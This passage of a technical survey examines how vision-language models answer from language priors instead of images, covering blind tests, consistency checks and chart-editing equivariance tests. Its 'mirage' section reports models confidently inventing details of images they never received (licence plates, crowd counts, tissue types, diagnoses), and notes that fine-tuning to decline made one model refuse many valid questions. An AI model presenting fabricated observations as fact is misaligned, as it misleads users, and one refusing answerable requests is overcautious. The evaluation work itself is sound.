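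Correcting contradictions after training has the same weakness. Tascon-Morales and colleagues reversed the second answer in each contradictory pair of yes-or-no answers from LXMERT. Consistency rose from 76.24% to 87.56%, but accuracy fell from 75.10% to 65.82%, evidently because the rule often reversed a correct answer.

A consistency loss can still help when the model has already learned from the ordinary loss to answer one of two linked questions from the image, because it then trains the model to make the other answer agree. That may be what happened with the eye scans, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points. The training set had fewer than 10,000 questions and answers, so the extra constraint may have helped more than it did on the larger datasets. Training a question-only version of the same model with the same loss would show how much of the gain depends on the scans.

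## 2024–2026: large vision-language models without the image

The VQA networks of 2015 to 2018 learned the usual answers mainly from their training questions, so researchers could weaken the prior by changing those questions. A current vision-language model usually starts from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. It has learned that bananas are yellow and toilets are white before it receives any pictures, and rebalancing one VQA dataset doesn't remove that knowledge.

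### Why training on images may not remove the prior

Further training with images gives a model only a limited incentive to use them, as Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. Ordinary training penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. Let V be the image. The best model that ignores images has an average loss of H(A|Q), and the best model that uses them has an average loss of H(A|Q,V). The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known:

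I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V).

In the earlier banana example, where 80% of the photographs show yellow bananas, the best blind model is only 0.72 bits per question worse than a perfect one. When the answer to a question is "yes" 98% of the time, the difference is 0.14 bits. The argument concerns ideal models, so it doesn't establish how much a real model uses its images.

Ordinary training data also pairs every question with a suitable image, so the loss never penalises anything the model does when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then behaves as if it were averaging over the images it would expect with that question:

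p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv,

where p̂(v | q) is how likely the model takes image v to be, given question q. If nearly all the expected bananas are yellow, the answer is "yellow". This is a hypothesis about the model's behaviour, and they did not measure such an average inside a model.

### Questions that at least one model can answer blind

Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, gave 27 fairly small models (1 to 10 billion parameters) the questions from 33 datasets without the images. They used the results to build DatBench, a benchmark that leaves out questions models can answer without seeing the image.

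They report that the models could answer over 70% of the questions in VQA v2 without the image, even though Goyal and colleagues had balanced that dataset. Some questions in the collection need only general knowledge, such as how many stages a mosquito goes through as it develops. Others ask about something with a typical appearance, such as the colour of a toilet. A few contain all the information needed to answer them, such as how many times the digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30.

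The 70% is the share of questions counted as solvable, not the accuracy of any one model. An open-ended question counted as solvable if any of the 27 models answered it correctly. If one blind model says "yes" to both images in a complementary pair and another says "no" to both, both questions count as solvable, although neither model gets the pair right. The result therefore doesn't show that balancing failed. On a multiple-choice question with four options, at least one of 27 random guessers would almost certainly pick the right answer. Joshi and colleagues set a higher threshold for these questions.

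They also found that the images raised average accuracy by 60 percentage points on counting questions and 42 on locating objects, but by only 15 on spatial reasoning and 13 on mathematics. As on DAQUAR, a small gain may arise partly because the models read the images poorly.

Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar count with five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For 2,190 of the 4,751 questions (46%), at least one model answered correctly without the image. The table breaks this down by question format. The figure for open-ended questions is calculated from the total and the other two rows, and the last column gives the chance that at least one of five independent random guessers would be right.

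| Format | Questions | At least one model right | At least one guesser right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 2,280 | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Yes/no | 536 | 86.2% | 96.9% |
| Other open-ended | 1,935 | about 17% | close to 0% |

On multiple-choice and yes/no questions, the five models did worse than random guessers would. This is partly because GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions without images. It also returned nothing for 38% of the questions with images, so many of these empty replies were probably technical failures rather than refusals to guess. Models with a shared prior would also tend to make the same guesses, which reduces the chance that at least one is right. Leaving out any one of the five gives a total between 38% and 46%.

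The 46% is therefore weak evidence about the language prior. The 17% for open-ended questions is stronger evidence, because a random answer would rarely be right.

### Describing images that don't exist

A model can also confidently describe, in detail, an image it was never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call this a mirage and distinguish it from hallucination, where a model adds false details to a real input.

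The Phantom-0 test has 200 questions in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, licence plates and paintings. Each question asks about an image that is not provided. GPT-5 classified a reply as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

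Some replies were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported the licence plate "BYR 3342" and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose for nearly every model, and most reached 90% to 100%. Telling the models that there was one attachment also raised the rate sharply. Models in ordinary chat interfaces reported the missing image more often, but this advantage disappeared when the prompt mentioned an attachment. These prompts wrongly imply that an image is present, so the results may partly reflect how readily a model accepts what the user says. The situation is still realistic, because an image can fail to upload while the rest of the request goes through.

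The exact rates depend on the judge. Ahmed and colleagues used the same judging instructions with a different model and checked its verdicts against human labels. The human labels confirmed only 48% of the replies it had labeled as mirages. Their sample included wrong images as well as blank ones, so the figure doesn't apply directly to Phantom-0, but the published rates may well be too high.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested ten open models on blank or wrong images, using a judge that received a description of what the model had been shown. The models answered as if the image were suitable in 45% to 88% of cases. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate was 45% at 7 billion parameters, 39% at 32 billion and 28% at 72 billion. Their second judge also overcounted mirages, but the differences suggest that larger models do this less often.

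Further training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B supports their account of the cause. Training only on questions with the correct images raised the rate from 45% to 96%. Adding blank and wrong images, with instructions to decline, lowered it to 6%. But the model then also declined to answer 22% of questions with the correct image, up from 2% before the training.

A mirage can make a model's answers more consistent. Once a model has described a nonexistent banana as yellow, it can use that description to answer later questions about the banana's color. Asadi and colleagues note that replies based on a mirage can be completely coherent.

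Repeated sampling may expose some mirages. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. The diagnoses varied, and overall more of them were diseases than normal findings. Disagreement among the samples would be a useful warning here, but less useful where the model's prior is more concentrated on one answer.

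### How much accuracy remains

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The table gives percentages for three models on three benchmarks, which cover university subjects, medical questions and microscopy, in that order. The blind scores, from tests without images, were calculated from the reported numbers of correct answers. The last column gives accuracy with images on the questions that none of the three models had answered correctly without them, about a quarter of each benchmark.

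| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 52.3 |
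| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 23.2 |

Some of the accuracy that a model keeps without the image is due to chance. GPT-5.1 keeps 71% of its accuracy on MicroVQA, but random guessing among five options would score 20%. Subtracting 20 points from its scores with and without the image lowers the 71% to 57%.

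Asadi and colleagues say that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. By their own counts, this is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM, where images added 39.9 points to a score of 37.9% without them, or on MicroVQA, where they added 36.7 points to 32.1%. Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks, so it gained the most from the images.

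The last column is also evidence that the models use images. A model that gave the same answers with and without the images would score zero on the remaining questions, because the researchers removed every question it had answered correctly without them. On MMMU-Pro, the models scored 67% to 73%. On MicroVQA, they scored about as well as random guessing, but the questions left after this filtering may be unusually hard or have wrong answer keys.

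A model's blind accuracy also depends on how researchers ask for the answer. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without this warning in 23 subjects and worse in 5. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons differently when it treats a missing image as present. They didn't examine its internal workings, and the warning may instead have made it more cautious. In either case, a test that asks a model to guess can underestimate how many questions it can answer blind.

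Dataset-specific priors haven't disappeared either. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, which is meant to test X-ray reading, it beat the leading vision-language models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. A blind model trained on DAQUAR had beaten people in 2015, but those people were also guessing without the photographs.

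### When the picture contradicts the prior

Testing a model on images that contradict the prior gives more direct evidence than removing the image. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced ViLP, a benchmark with three images for each question. Each image has a different correct answer, and only one matches what the question suggests. A deterministic blind model can therefore get at most one of the three right. GPT-4o scored about 66%, so it must have used many of the images, but people were almost always right.

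NaturalBench, by Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), extends the complementary pairs of VQA v2. Each group has two photographs and two questions, and each question has a different answer for each photograph. A model gets credit for a group only if all four answers are right. A deterministic blind model scores zero because it gives the same answer for both photographs, and tossing a coin for each answer would get one group in 16 right on average. GPT-4o and other leading models of the time trailed people by 50 to 70 percentage points. As with VQA v2, some of these failures may come from misreading the photographs rather than ignoring them.

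In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues altered familiar subjects, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo. Leading models counted correctly only about 17% of the time on average. The remembered number is wrong for these pictures, so a model that relies on its knowledge of the logo will answer "3". All three benchmarks tested models that are no longer current, and newer ones may do better.

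Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, used an image generator to replace an object in a photograph with an unrelated one, then asked whether the original object was there. The correct answer was always "no", but six open models said "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. These wrong answers could come from the question, the rest of the scene or a failure to notice the change, and the paper's other experiments help to separate these explanations.

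### Hiding part of the image, or all of it

Lan and colleagues tested seven open models on three benchmarks with part of each image covered or the whole image removed. The table shows the range of accuracy across the models.

| Image | POPE | A-OKVQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94–98% | 77–90% | 79–92% |
| Three quarters covered in black | 76–81% | 64–72% | 66–81% |
| None | 50–57% | 38–51% | 50–56% |

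POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, so models without the image score about 50%, as they do on MME. Lan and colleagues also describe the A-OKVQA results as near chance, but its multiple-choice questions normally have four options, which would put chance at 25%. General knowledge probably still helps on A-OKVQA, because the benchmark is designed to require it.

Covering three quarters of the image lowered accuracy much less than removing the whole image. The models may still have used the remaining quarter, which may contain the object in the question or enough of the scene to make a good guess.

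To test whether the models depended on the object itself, Lan and colleagues covered only that object in images from POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes". With the complete image, the models said "yes" 93% to 99% of the time. With only the object's pixels blacked out, they still said "yes" 67% to 94% of the time. A black rectangle over the object and the area around it lowered this to between 44% and 84%. Blacking out only the object's pixels leaves its outline visible, so some models may have recognised the object from its shape. The rectangle hides the outline, which may partly explain the larger drop.

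Lan and colleagues also compared the probabilities the models gave to "yes" and "no", using the difference log p(yes) − log p(no). With no image, the two answers were about equally likely. After the object had been covered or replaced, "yes" was still more likely. The question alone can't explain this, so the rest of the scene must have contributed. A baseball field, for example, makes a glove likely even if the glove has been replaced.

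The strongest evidence that models use images comes from Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*. They collected 540 images and their original questions from 21 benchmarks and tested six open models with and without the images. The models gave free-form answers, and another language model judged whether their answers matched the answer key.

| Model | With image | Without image |
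|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 8.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 6.7% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 5.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2% | 7.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 39.8% | 5.4% |

Removing the image must have changed at least 61% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers and at least 34% of Llama's. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that vision-language models mostly ignore images.

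Singla and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write harder questions directly from the images. Accuracy on these questions fell to between 10% and 42%, but that drop alone is weak evidence of reliance on the prior. Human reviewers corrected 43% of the generated answers, which suggests many of the questions were difficult even for the model that wrote them. Without the images, the six open models got only 2% to 4% of these questions right.

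### Why the findings are compatible

The high mirage rates count confident answers, whether or not they are correct, while the low blind scores measure accuracy. A model that invents a licence plate for every missing photograph has a mirage rate of 100% and an accuracy of nearly zero. Lan and colleagues also found that models gave definite answers without an image, even after the researchers added the option "unknown" to their yes-or-no questions. Six of the seven models never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time.

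Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how researchers count correct answers. Singla and colleagues report blind scores for individual models, while Ahmed and colleagues' 46% is the share of questions that at least one of five models answered correctly. If the six models in the table above had each answered different questions correctly, their combined score would have been 39%. Ahmed and colleagues' five models together answered 17% of open-ended questions correctly, which is also compatible with each model scoring below 10%. Multiple-choice and yes/no questions raise blind scores further because models can guess the right answer by chance.

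The questions also differ in how easily a model can guess the answers without the image. Singla and colleagues included many questions whose answers a model is unlikely to guess, such as the number on a particular sign or the value of a bar in a chart. Answers about typical medical findings are easier to guess. In the ten domains tested by Ahmed and colleagues, the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, so a single figure for how much models rely on images would be misleading.

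A blind test removes the whole image, so it measures only P(A|Q), the usual answers given the question. When masking hides only the relevant object, a model can still recognize the general scene, such as a baseball field, and use P(A|Q, scene), the usual answers given both the question and the scene. This is why accuracy can hold up when the object is masked but drop when the whole image is removed.

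Such an answer depends on the image, but it isn't grounded as defined earlier, because it doesn't change when the relevant object does. It can also pass a consistency check. For example, a model that infers a glove from the baseball field may give two answers that agree, saying that there is a glove and that the scene contains baseball equipment. Removing the whole photograph could change both answers and make them look grounded. Replacing only the glove would show that the model was guessing from the scene.

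## 2024–2026: judging answers by consistency when the correct answer is unknown

Replacing a glove in a picture exposes a guess only if the tester knows what the new picture shows. People often ask a vision-language model about their own images because they don't know the correct answer. Expert labels may be too expensive, or the task may be too new for anyone to have labelled it. A model may also be better at a task than the people checking it, so their disagreement is weak evidence that it is wrong. Consistency checks are attractive in all these situations because they only compare a model's answers with each other.

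### Checking a model that may be better than its examiners

Fluri and colleagues tried the idea on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human. People can't reliably say how good a difficult position is, but even a beginner knows that some positions must be equally good. For example, if a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating it doesn't change either side's chances.

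Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting boards without pawns produced ratings that differed by more than 0.25, when they should have matched, for 0.6% of positions. Swapping the two players' pieces did so for only 0.01%. The number of faults found therefore depends heavily on the check. It also depends on the effort spent looking, since a search designed to find inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

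As with the World Cup forecasts, failing a check proves that at least one rating is wrong, but passing doesn't prove that any rating is right. A program that rated every position as a draw would pass all the chess checks, much as a system that calls every banana yellow would pass a check that rewords the question.

They also suggest that consistency tests might help detect dishonest answers, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That assumption is weaker for questions about images, because the language prior supplies false answers that already agree with each other.

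### Abstaining when the rewordings disagree

Khan and Fu use agreement to decide which of a VQA model's answers to accept. Their method needs no access to the model's internals.

1. Ask the model the original question about the image and record its answer.
2. Give the image and that answer to a smaller model, which generates a question that the answer would fit.
3. Ask the first model the new question about the same image and check whether its answer is the same.
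4. Repeat the second and third steps, up to five times in their experiments, and abstain if too few answers match.

They tested BLIP and ALBEF, which have about 200 million parameters each, and BLIP-2, which has 11 billion. The questions came from VQA v2; OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge; and AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to fool VQA models. The table gives BLIP's accuracy, calculated from the error rates in the paper.

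| Dataset | All questions | Questions where all five rewordings agree |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 84% | 91–92% |
| OK-VQA | 48% | 55–60% |
| AdVQA | 43% | 45–50% |

The paper prints identical detailed figures for BLIP and ALBEF on VQA v2, probably by mistake, but they fit its other results for BLIP.

Agreement cut the error rate roughly in half on VQA v2, but at least 40% of the unanimous answers on OK-VQA were still wrong. The gain was smallest on AdVQA, where Khan and Fu also report the weakest correlation between agreement and accuracy. People chose AdVQA's questions because models got them wrong, not because the images contradicted the prior, so the result doesn't isolate reliance on the prior. It does suggest that agreement is least informative on questions that models tend to get wrong, where a warning would be most useful.

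Requiring agreement also means giving up many answers. By answering only when it is most confident, BLIP can answer 25% of OK-VQA questions with an error rate of 20%. Among the questions where all five rewordings agree, it can answer 44% at the same error rate. But only about 40% of questions meet that condition, so this is about 18% of the whole dataset. Adding the requirement therefore reduces the number of answers when the model's confidence scores are available. Agreement is more useful when those scores are missing or unreliable, which is the situation Khan and Fu had in mind.

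Questions generated from a model's own answer may also favour that answer, which could lead the model to repeat a mistake. For the answer "scissors", one generated question was "what are the scissors being used for?". When the researchers supplied the answer "unicorns" for a picture of surfers, the generator asked what animals were in the water.

Khan and Fu did not run the models without the images, so their results can't show how much of the correlation depends on them.

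### Accepting one option and rejecting the others

Gu and colleagues proposed a stricter check, the Vision-Language Logical Consistency Metric. A model first chooses among several options, then answers a separate yes-or-no question about each one. To be consistent, it must say "yes" to the option it chose and "no" to all the others. Gu and colleagues call the first requirement the sufficient condition and the second the necessary condition.

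Let P_MC(k) be the probability that the model chooses option k from the list, and P_YN(k) the probability that it says "yes" to option k alone. The score for a question is

LC = maxₖ √( P_MC(k) × √( P_YN(k) × minᵢ≠ₖ (1 − P_YN(i)) ) ).

The score is near 1 if one option does well in both formats and the model firmly rejects the rest. The formula doesn't use the correct answer.

A model that ignores the image can still get a high consistency score. Suppose the options for a banana's colour are yellow, green, brown and purple. The model chooses "yellow" with probability 0.95. When asked about each colour separately, it answers "yes" with probability 0.95 for yellow and 0.05 for each of the others. Its score is 0.95 for every photograph, including those of green bananas.

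The general form of the metric also applies the necessary condition to the image, so the answer should no longer hold when the image is replaced. The multiple-choice version omits this check. Gu and colleagues mention mirages as a weakness of accuracy scores, but a model that invents an image and describes it coherently would also do well on their multiple-choice version.

The version for NaturalBench, which groups two images with two questions, does vary the image. In two of its four tests, the model sees one image and chooses which question fits it, and in the other two, it sees one question and chooses which image fits. The metric compares each choice with the model's yes-or-no answers and averages the four tests to get the final score.

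Suppose a blind model is certain that the answer to one question is "yes" and to the other is "no". It can get full marks on the two tests that keep the image fixed, because it always picks the "yes" question and its yes-or-no answers agree with that choice. It gets zero on the two tests that compare images, because its yes-or-no answers are the same for both images. Its final score is 0.5, slightly above 0.48, the highest average that Gu and colleagues report for the 11 open models they tested.

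Those models did use the images. The best of them answered 61% of the questions correctly for both images, which a deterministic blind model can't do. But the average combines tests a blind model can pass with tests it can't. Separate scores for the two kinds would better measure how the models use images.

Across the 11 models, the correlation between the metric and ordinary accuracy ranged from 0.54 on MMMU, a benchmark of university subjects, to 0.92 on part of NegBench, which tests negation. Gu and colleagues emphasize more the metric's correlation with a combined score for multiple-choice and yes-or-no accuracy, which ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. Some of that correlation arises because the metric and the combined score use the same answers.

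These correlations compare whole models, and a metric can rank models well without identifying which of a model's answers are wrong. Gu and colleagues therefore also selected answers that had a probability above 0.5 in both formats. For models with an average metric above 0.3, usually more than 80% of the selected answers were correct. On MMMU, where no model's overall accuracy exceeded 58%, that would be a real improvement, but only two models there had an average above 0.3. On the easier part of NegBench, seven of the 11 models were more than 80% accurate without any selection. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a biased model's consistent answer may be wrong.

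### Training a model on its own agreement

Agreement can also replace labels in training. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* that models often mention an object in a long description and then deny it is there when asked directly. In their method, the model writes three descriptions of an image, then answers a short question about each object mentioned, such as "Is there a potted plant in the image?". Each "no" counts against the description, and training makes the model favour descriptions with fewer "no" answers.

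In a manual check of 100 short answers from each of two models, LLaVA-v1.5 was right 94% of the time when it answered "no" to questions about whether an object was present, 80% for questions about an object's attributes and 77% for questions about its relations to other objects. A contradiction between a long and a short answer was therefore a good sign of a real error, at least for objects.

Training reduced the share of LLaVA-v1.5's descriptions that contained hallucinations from 36.4% to 10.3% on AMBER, a hallucination benchmark. The model still mentioned 50.2% of the objects in the images, compared with 51.4% before training. This is good evidence that the descriptions matched the images better, since mentioning fewer objects to avoid errors would have lowered this share much more. The effect was small for a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL, whose hallucination rate fell from 26.6% to 25.2%.

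Some of LLaVA-v1.5's improvement on AMBER's yes-or-no questions about whether an object exists may come from a greater tendency to say "no". Its accuracy on these questions rose from 71.5% to 91.7%, but the correct answer to all of them is "no". On questions about relations, its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 64.5%, and the reported precision and recall imply that it said "no" nearly twice as often as before.

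Han and colleagues name the association "bananas are yellow" as a possible cause of hallucinations. Their method can't detect the resulting error if the long and short answers both follow that association. If one description calls a green banana yellow and the model then confirms that it is yellow, the method finds no inconsistency. The main experiments always supply the image, so they don't show how often the two answers would agree without it.

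In *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025) adjust a model while it is being used. They make several versions of each input by rewording the question, changing the style of the image or covering part of an object. They then use a few training steps to push the model towards giving the most common answer for every version. The table shows the results for Qwen2-VL, with the figure before adjustment first.

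| Versions of the input | Agreement, % | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | 65.8 → 93.6 | 66.7 → 72.1 |
| Restyled images | 61.7 → 99.1 | 21.1 → 22.6 |
| Partly covered objects | 34.6 → 99.5 | 29.1 → 30.4 |

Accuracy rose by five points for reworded questions, probably because the most common answer was often right when an occasional answer was wrong. For restyled images, the answers agreed almost perfectly after adjustment, but more than three quarters of them were still scored as wrong. The scoring compares text, so it may reject some correct answers that are worded differently. Even so, agreement was no longer useful for finding errors, because almost every set of answers agreed.

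Restyling an image doesn't change the correct answer, so a model that ignores the image would also pass a test of whether its answers stay the same. Chou and colleagues include no comparison without images in their main experiments, and they acknowledge that their method may not correct a model's systematic biases.

### Why agreement often works

Checking whether answers agree requires no labels and no access to the model's internals, and agreement correlates with accuracy on average. This is to be expected if a model can read a picture but sometimes misunderstands a question, because rewording the question gives it another chance to understand.

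Suppose a model answers each of three wordings of a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.8, and its errors are independent. All three answers are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. When all three agree, they are right 98% of the time.

If the model gives the same wrong answer to every wording for one photograph in ten, unanimous answers are right only 81% of the time. That is still better than the model's average of 72%, but nearly all the wrong unanimous answers come from those photographs.

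Samples from a language model can also share mistakes when no image is involved. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) asked two models 100 general-knowledge questions and compared each answer with three further samples. One model gave nine wrong answers, and all three samples supported four of them. The same happened with two of the other model's eight wrong answers. These numbers are very small, but they show that repeated sampling can miss a substantial share of errors.

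Meyer and colleagues also found that the models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement did. A randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time, but higher agreement only about 78% of the time. Stated confidence may work less well on images, because a model can be very confident about a picture it never received.

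### Images that contradict the prior

A correlation between agreement and accuracy across a whole dataset mostly reflects typical images, because there are more of them. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, where 900 fit the language prior and 100 contradict it, the correlation could disappear among those 100 and still appear across the whole set.

| Photographs | Right when answers agree | Right when answers disagree |
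|---|---|---|
| Fit the prior | 760 of 800 (95%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Contradict the prior | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All | 776 of 880 (88%) | 54 of 120 (45%) |

Accepting only answers that agree raises accuracy over the whole set from 83% to 88%. But on photographs that contradict the prior, accuracy is 20% whether or not the answers agree. These photographs account for 47% of all errors and 62% of the errors among the accepted answers.

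Khan and Fu, among others, have measured the overall correlation. It may weaken or disappear on images that contradict the prior, but this is an inference from how blind answers behave. Khan and Fu compare datasets without separating typical from unusual images within them. Their method could be used to calculate the correlation separately for typical and unusual images in ViLP, where each question has one image that fits the prior and two that don't.

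Inconsistent answers could even be a sign that the image had some influence. A model that detects some green on a banana in a photograph may alternate between "green" and "yellow", while a model that ignores the photograph answers "yellow" every time. In that case, a rule that rejects inconsistent answers would remove the more grounded ones.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found a similar pattern in models' confidence, though it did not measure agreement. It counts a correct answer as grounded if the answer changes when the relevant part of the X-ray is masked. Qwen3-VL-32B gave its grounded correct answers an average probability of 82%, and its ungrounded ones 94%. The other models that used the images showed the same pattern, though the gap was smaller for two of them. The definition may partly explain this, because masking can more easily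 change an answer the model was already unsure about. Even so, selecting the most confident answers would tend to favour ones that didn't depend on the relevant part of the X-ray.

A question-only network scored 69% on GQA's consistency measure, so repeating the agreement check without the image would be a useful control. If the model gives the same unanimous answer both times, its agreement is no evidence that it used the image, although the answer may still be right.

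*Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) uses a similar comparison to estimate confidence. It runs each question through a vision-language model twice, once with the real image and once with the image blacked out, and records the model's internal activity. A small additional network then learns to distinguish answers driven by the image from those driven by the prior. The paper argues that a network trained without this contrast would give both kinds of answer similar confidence scores.

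Khanbayov and Kurban's edited charts are a stricter test than a blacked-out image because the answer has to change to match the edit.

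## 2026: checks that change the image

An unchanged answer may or may not count against a model, depending on what the tester did to the image. The tester can remove the image, change its style so that the correct answer stays the same, or change its content so that the correct answer changes. Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 40 in Japan, and a model answers "40" to any question about sales in Japan, regardless of the image.

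| Change to the chart | A good reader's answer | The blind answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | "There is no chart" | "40" | Suspicious, but not proof |
| Redraw it in other colours | "40" | "40" | Passes |
| Double every value | "80" | "40" | Fails |

Invariance requires the answer to stay the same when the image changes, and equivariance requires it to change in a known way. A model that ignores the image automatically passes every invariance check, just as it passes the earlier checks that blur or restyle the image.

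A model's answer may also change because the model is reacting to something irrelevant in the image. Testing for equivariance is stricter than testing for any change, because the answer has to change in the right way. The complementary photographs in VQA v2 also require a different answer, but people had to supply the correct answer for each one. A tester who doubles every value in a chart knows that the answer must double, even without knowing the original answer.

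### When an error survives an edit

Khanbayov and Kurban worked out which errors such edits can detect. An edit g changes the data behind a chart, and a program redraws the chart in the same style. The edit changes the correct answer by a known map φ. If g doubles every value, for example, φ doubles the answer.

Let a be the correct answer and e the model's error, so that the model reports e(a). After the edit, the correct answer is φ(a) and the model reports e(φ(a)). The tester has only the model's first answer to go on, and so expects φ(e(a)). The error escapes exactly when

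e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a)).

In other words, e and φ commute, meaning their order makes no difference. Suppose the true value is 40. One model adds 7 to every value it reads and another multiplies every value by 1.5.

| Error | First answer | After doubling: reported, expected | After adding 10: reported, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 7 | 47 | 87, 94 | 57, 57 |
| Multiplies by 1.5 | 60 | 120, 120 | 75, 70 |

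Doubling exposes only the first error, and adding 10 exposes only the second.

Changing an image's style doesn't change the correct answer, so φ is the identity map. Every error commutes with the identity, so the check misses every error that doesn't depend on style. More restyled versions won't expose these errors, and adding restyling to a set of content edits won't expose any of them that the edits miss.

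For numerical errors of the form e(a) = αa + β, two edits are enough. Multiplying the data by k leaves a gap between the reported and expected answers of

(αka + β) − k(αa + β) = β(1 − k),

and adding d leaves a gap of

(α(a + d) + β) − (αa + β + d) = d(α − 1).

If k is not 1 and d is not 0, both gaps are zero only when β = 0 and α = 1, that is, when there is no error. According to the paper's appendix, its proofs were drafted with AI assistance and still needed the authors' own derivation, but this algebra is easy to check by hand.

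The theorem assumes an exact comparison, but the experiments allow a 5% difference for numbers. A model that adds 3 to every value reads 40 as 43, an error of 7.5%. When the value is doubled, the model reports 83, only 3.5% below the expected 86. When 10 is added instead, it reports exactly the expected 53, so it passes both checks. The size of the edit matters as well as its type. Halving the value would expose the error, because the model would report 23 instead of the expected 21.5, a difference of 7%.

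Errors in labels are harder to detect. Suppose a model always confuses Japan with Brazil, and an edit swaps those two labels. If Japan has the tallest bar, the model says "Brazil" before the swap and "Japan" after it. Both answers are wrong, but the answer changes as the tester expects, so the error goes undetected. This happens whenever the model's mix-up commutes with the edit, meaning that applying the two in either order gives the same result. Of the 720 ways to rearrange six labels, including leaving them alone, 48 commute with a given swap, but only 6 commute with a cyclic relabelling, in which every label moves to the next bar.

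On 150 charts with six labels, the cyclic edit flagged 66 answers and the swap flagged 8. Khanbayov and Kurban say that this roughly eightfold difference matches their prediction, since 48 is eight times 6. But 48 and 6 are the numbers of errors that can escape each edit, while 66 and 8 are the numbers of answers flagged. If every rearrangement were equally likely, then under their theory the swap would catch about 93% of errors and the cyclic edit about 99%. The cyclic edit seems much better in practice, but its match with the predicted factor of eight looks like a coincidence.

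### What happens to a constant answer

We can use the same condition to tell when a content edit exposes a blind answer. Khanbayov and Kurban's proof covers constant answers (the case α = 0), but they don't apply the result to language priors. The derivation below uses their lemma but is not one of their findings.

A deterministic blind model gives the same answer c before and after the edit, so e(a) = c for every a. The condition for escaping becomes

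φ(c) = c.

A constant answer escapes only if the edit would leave that particular answer unchanged.

| Constant answer | Edit | Expected answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "40" | Add 10 | "50" | Exposed |
| "40" | Double | "80" | Exposed |
| "0" | Add 10 | "10" | Exposed |
| "0" | Double | "0" | Escapes |
| "Japan" | Swap Japan and Brazil | "Brazil" | Exposed |
| "France" | Swap Japan and Brazil | "France" | Escapes |

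Adding a non-zero amount exposes any constant numerical answer, and scaling does the same unless that answer is zero. Swapping two labels does not expose a constant answer that is neither of them. A cyclic relabelling moves every label on the chart, so it exposes a constant answer that uses any of them.

If the edit adds only 2, the expected answer is 42, and a model that always answers "40" still passes because it is within the 5% tolerance. As with complementary images, a blind model that answers at random can also pass by luck, so the tester needs several edits.

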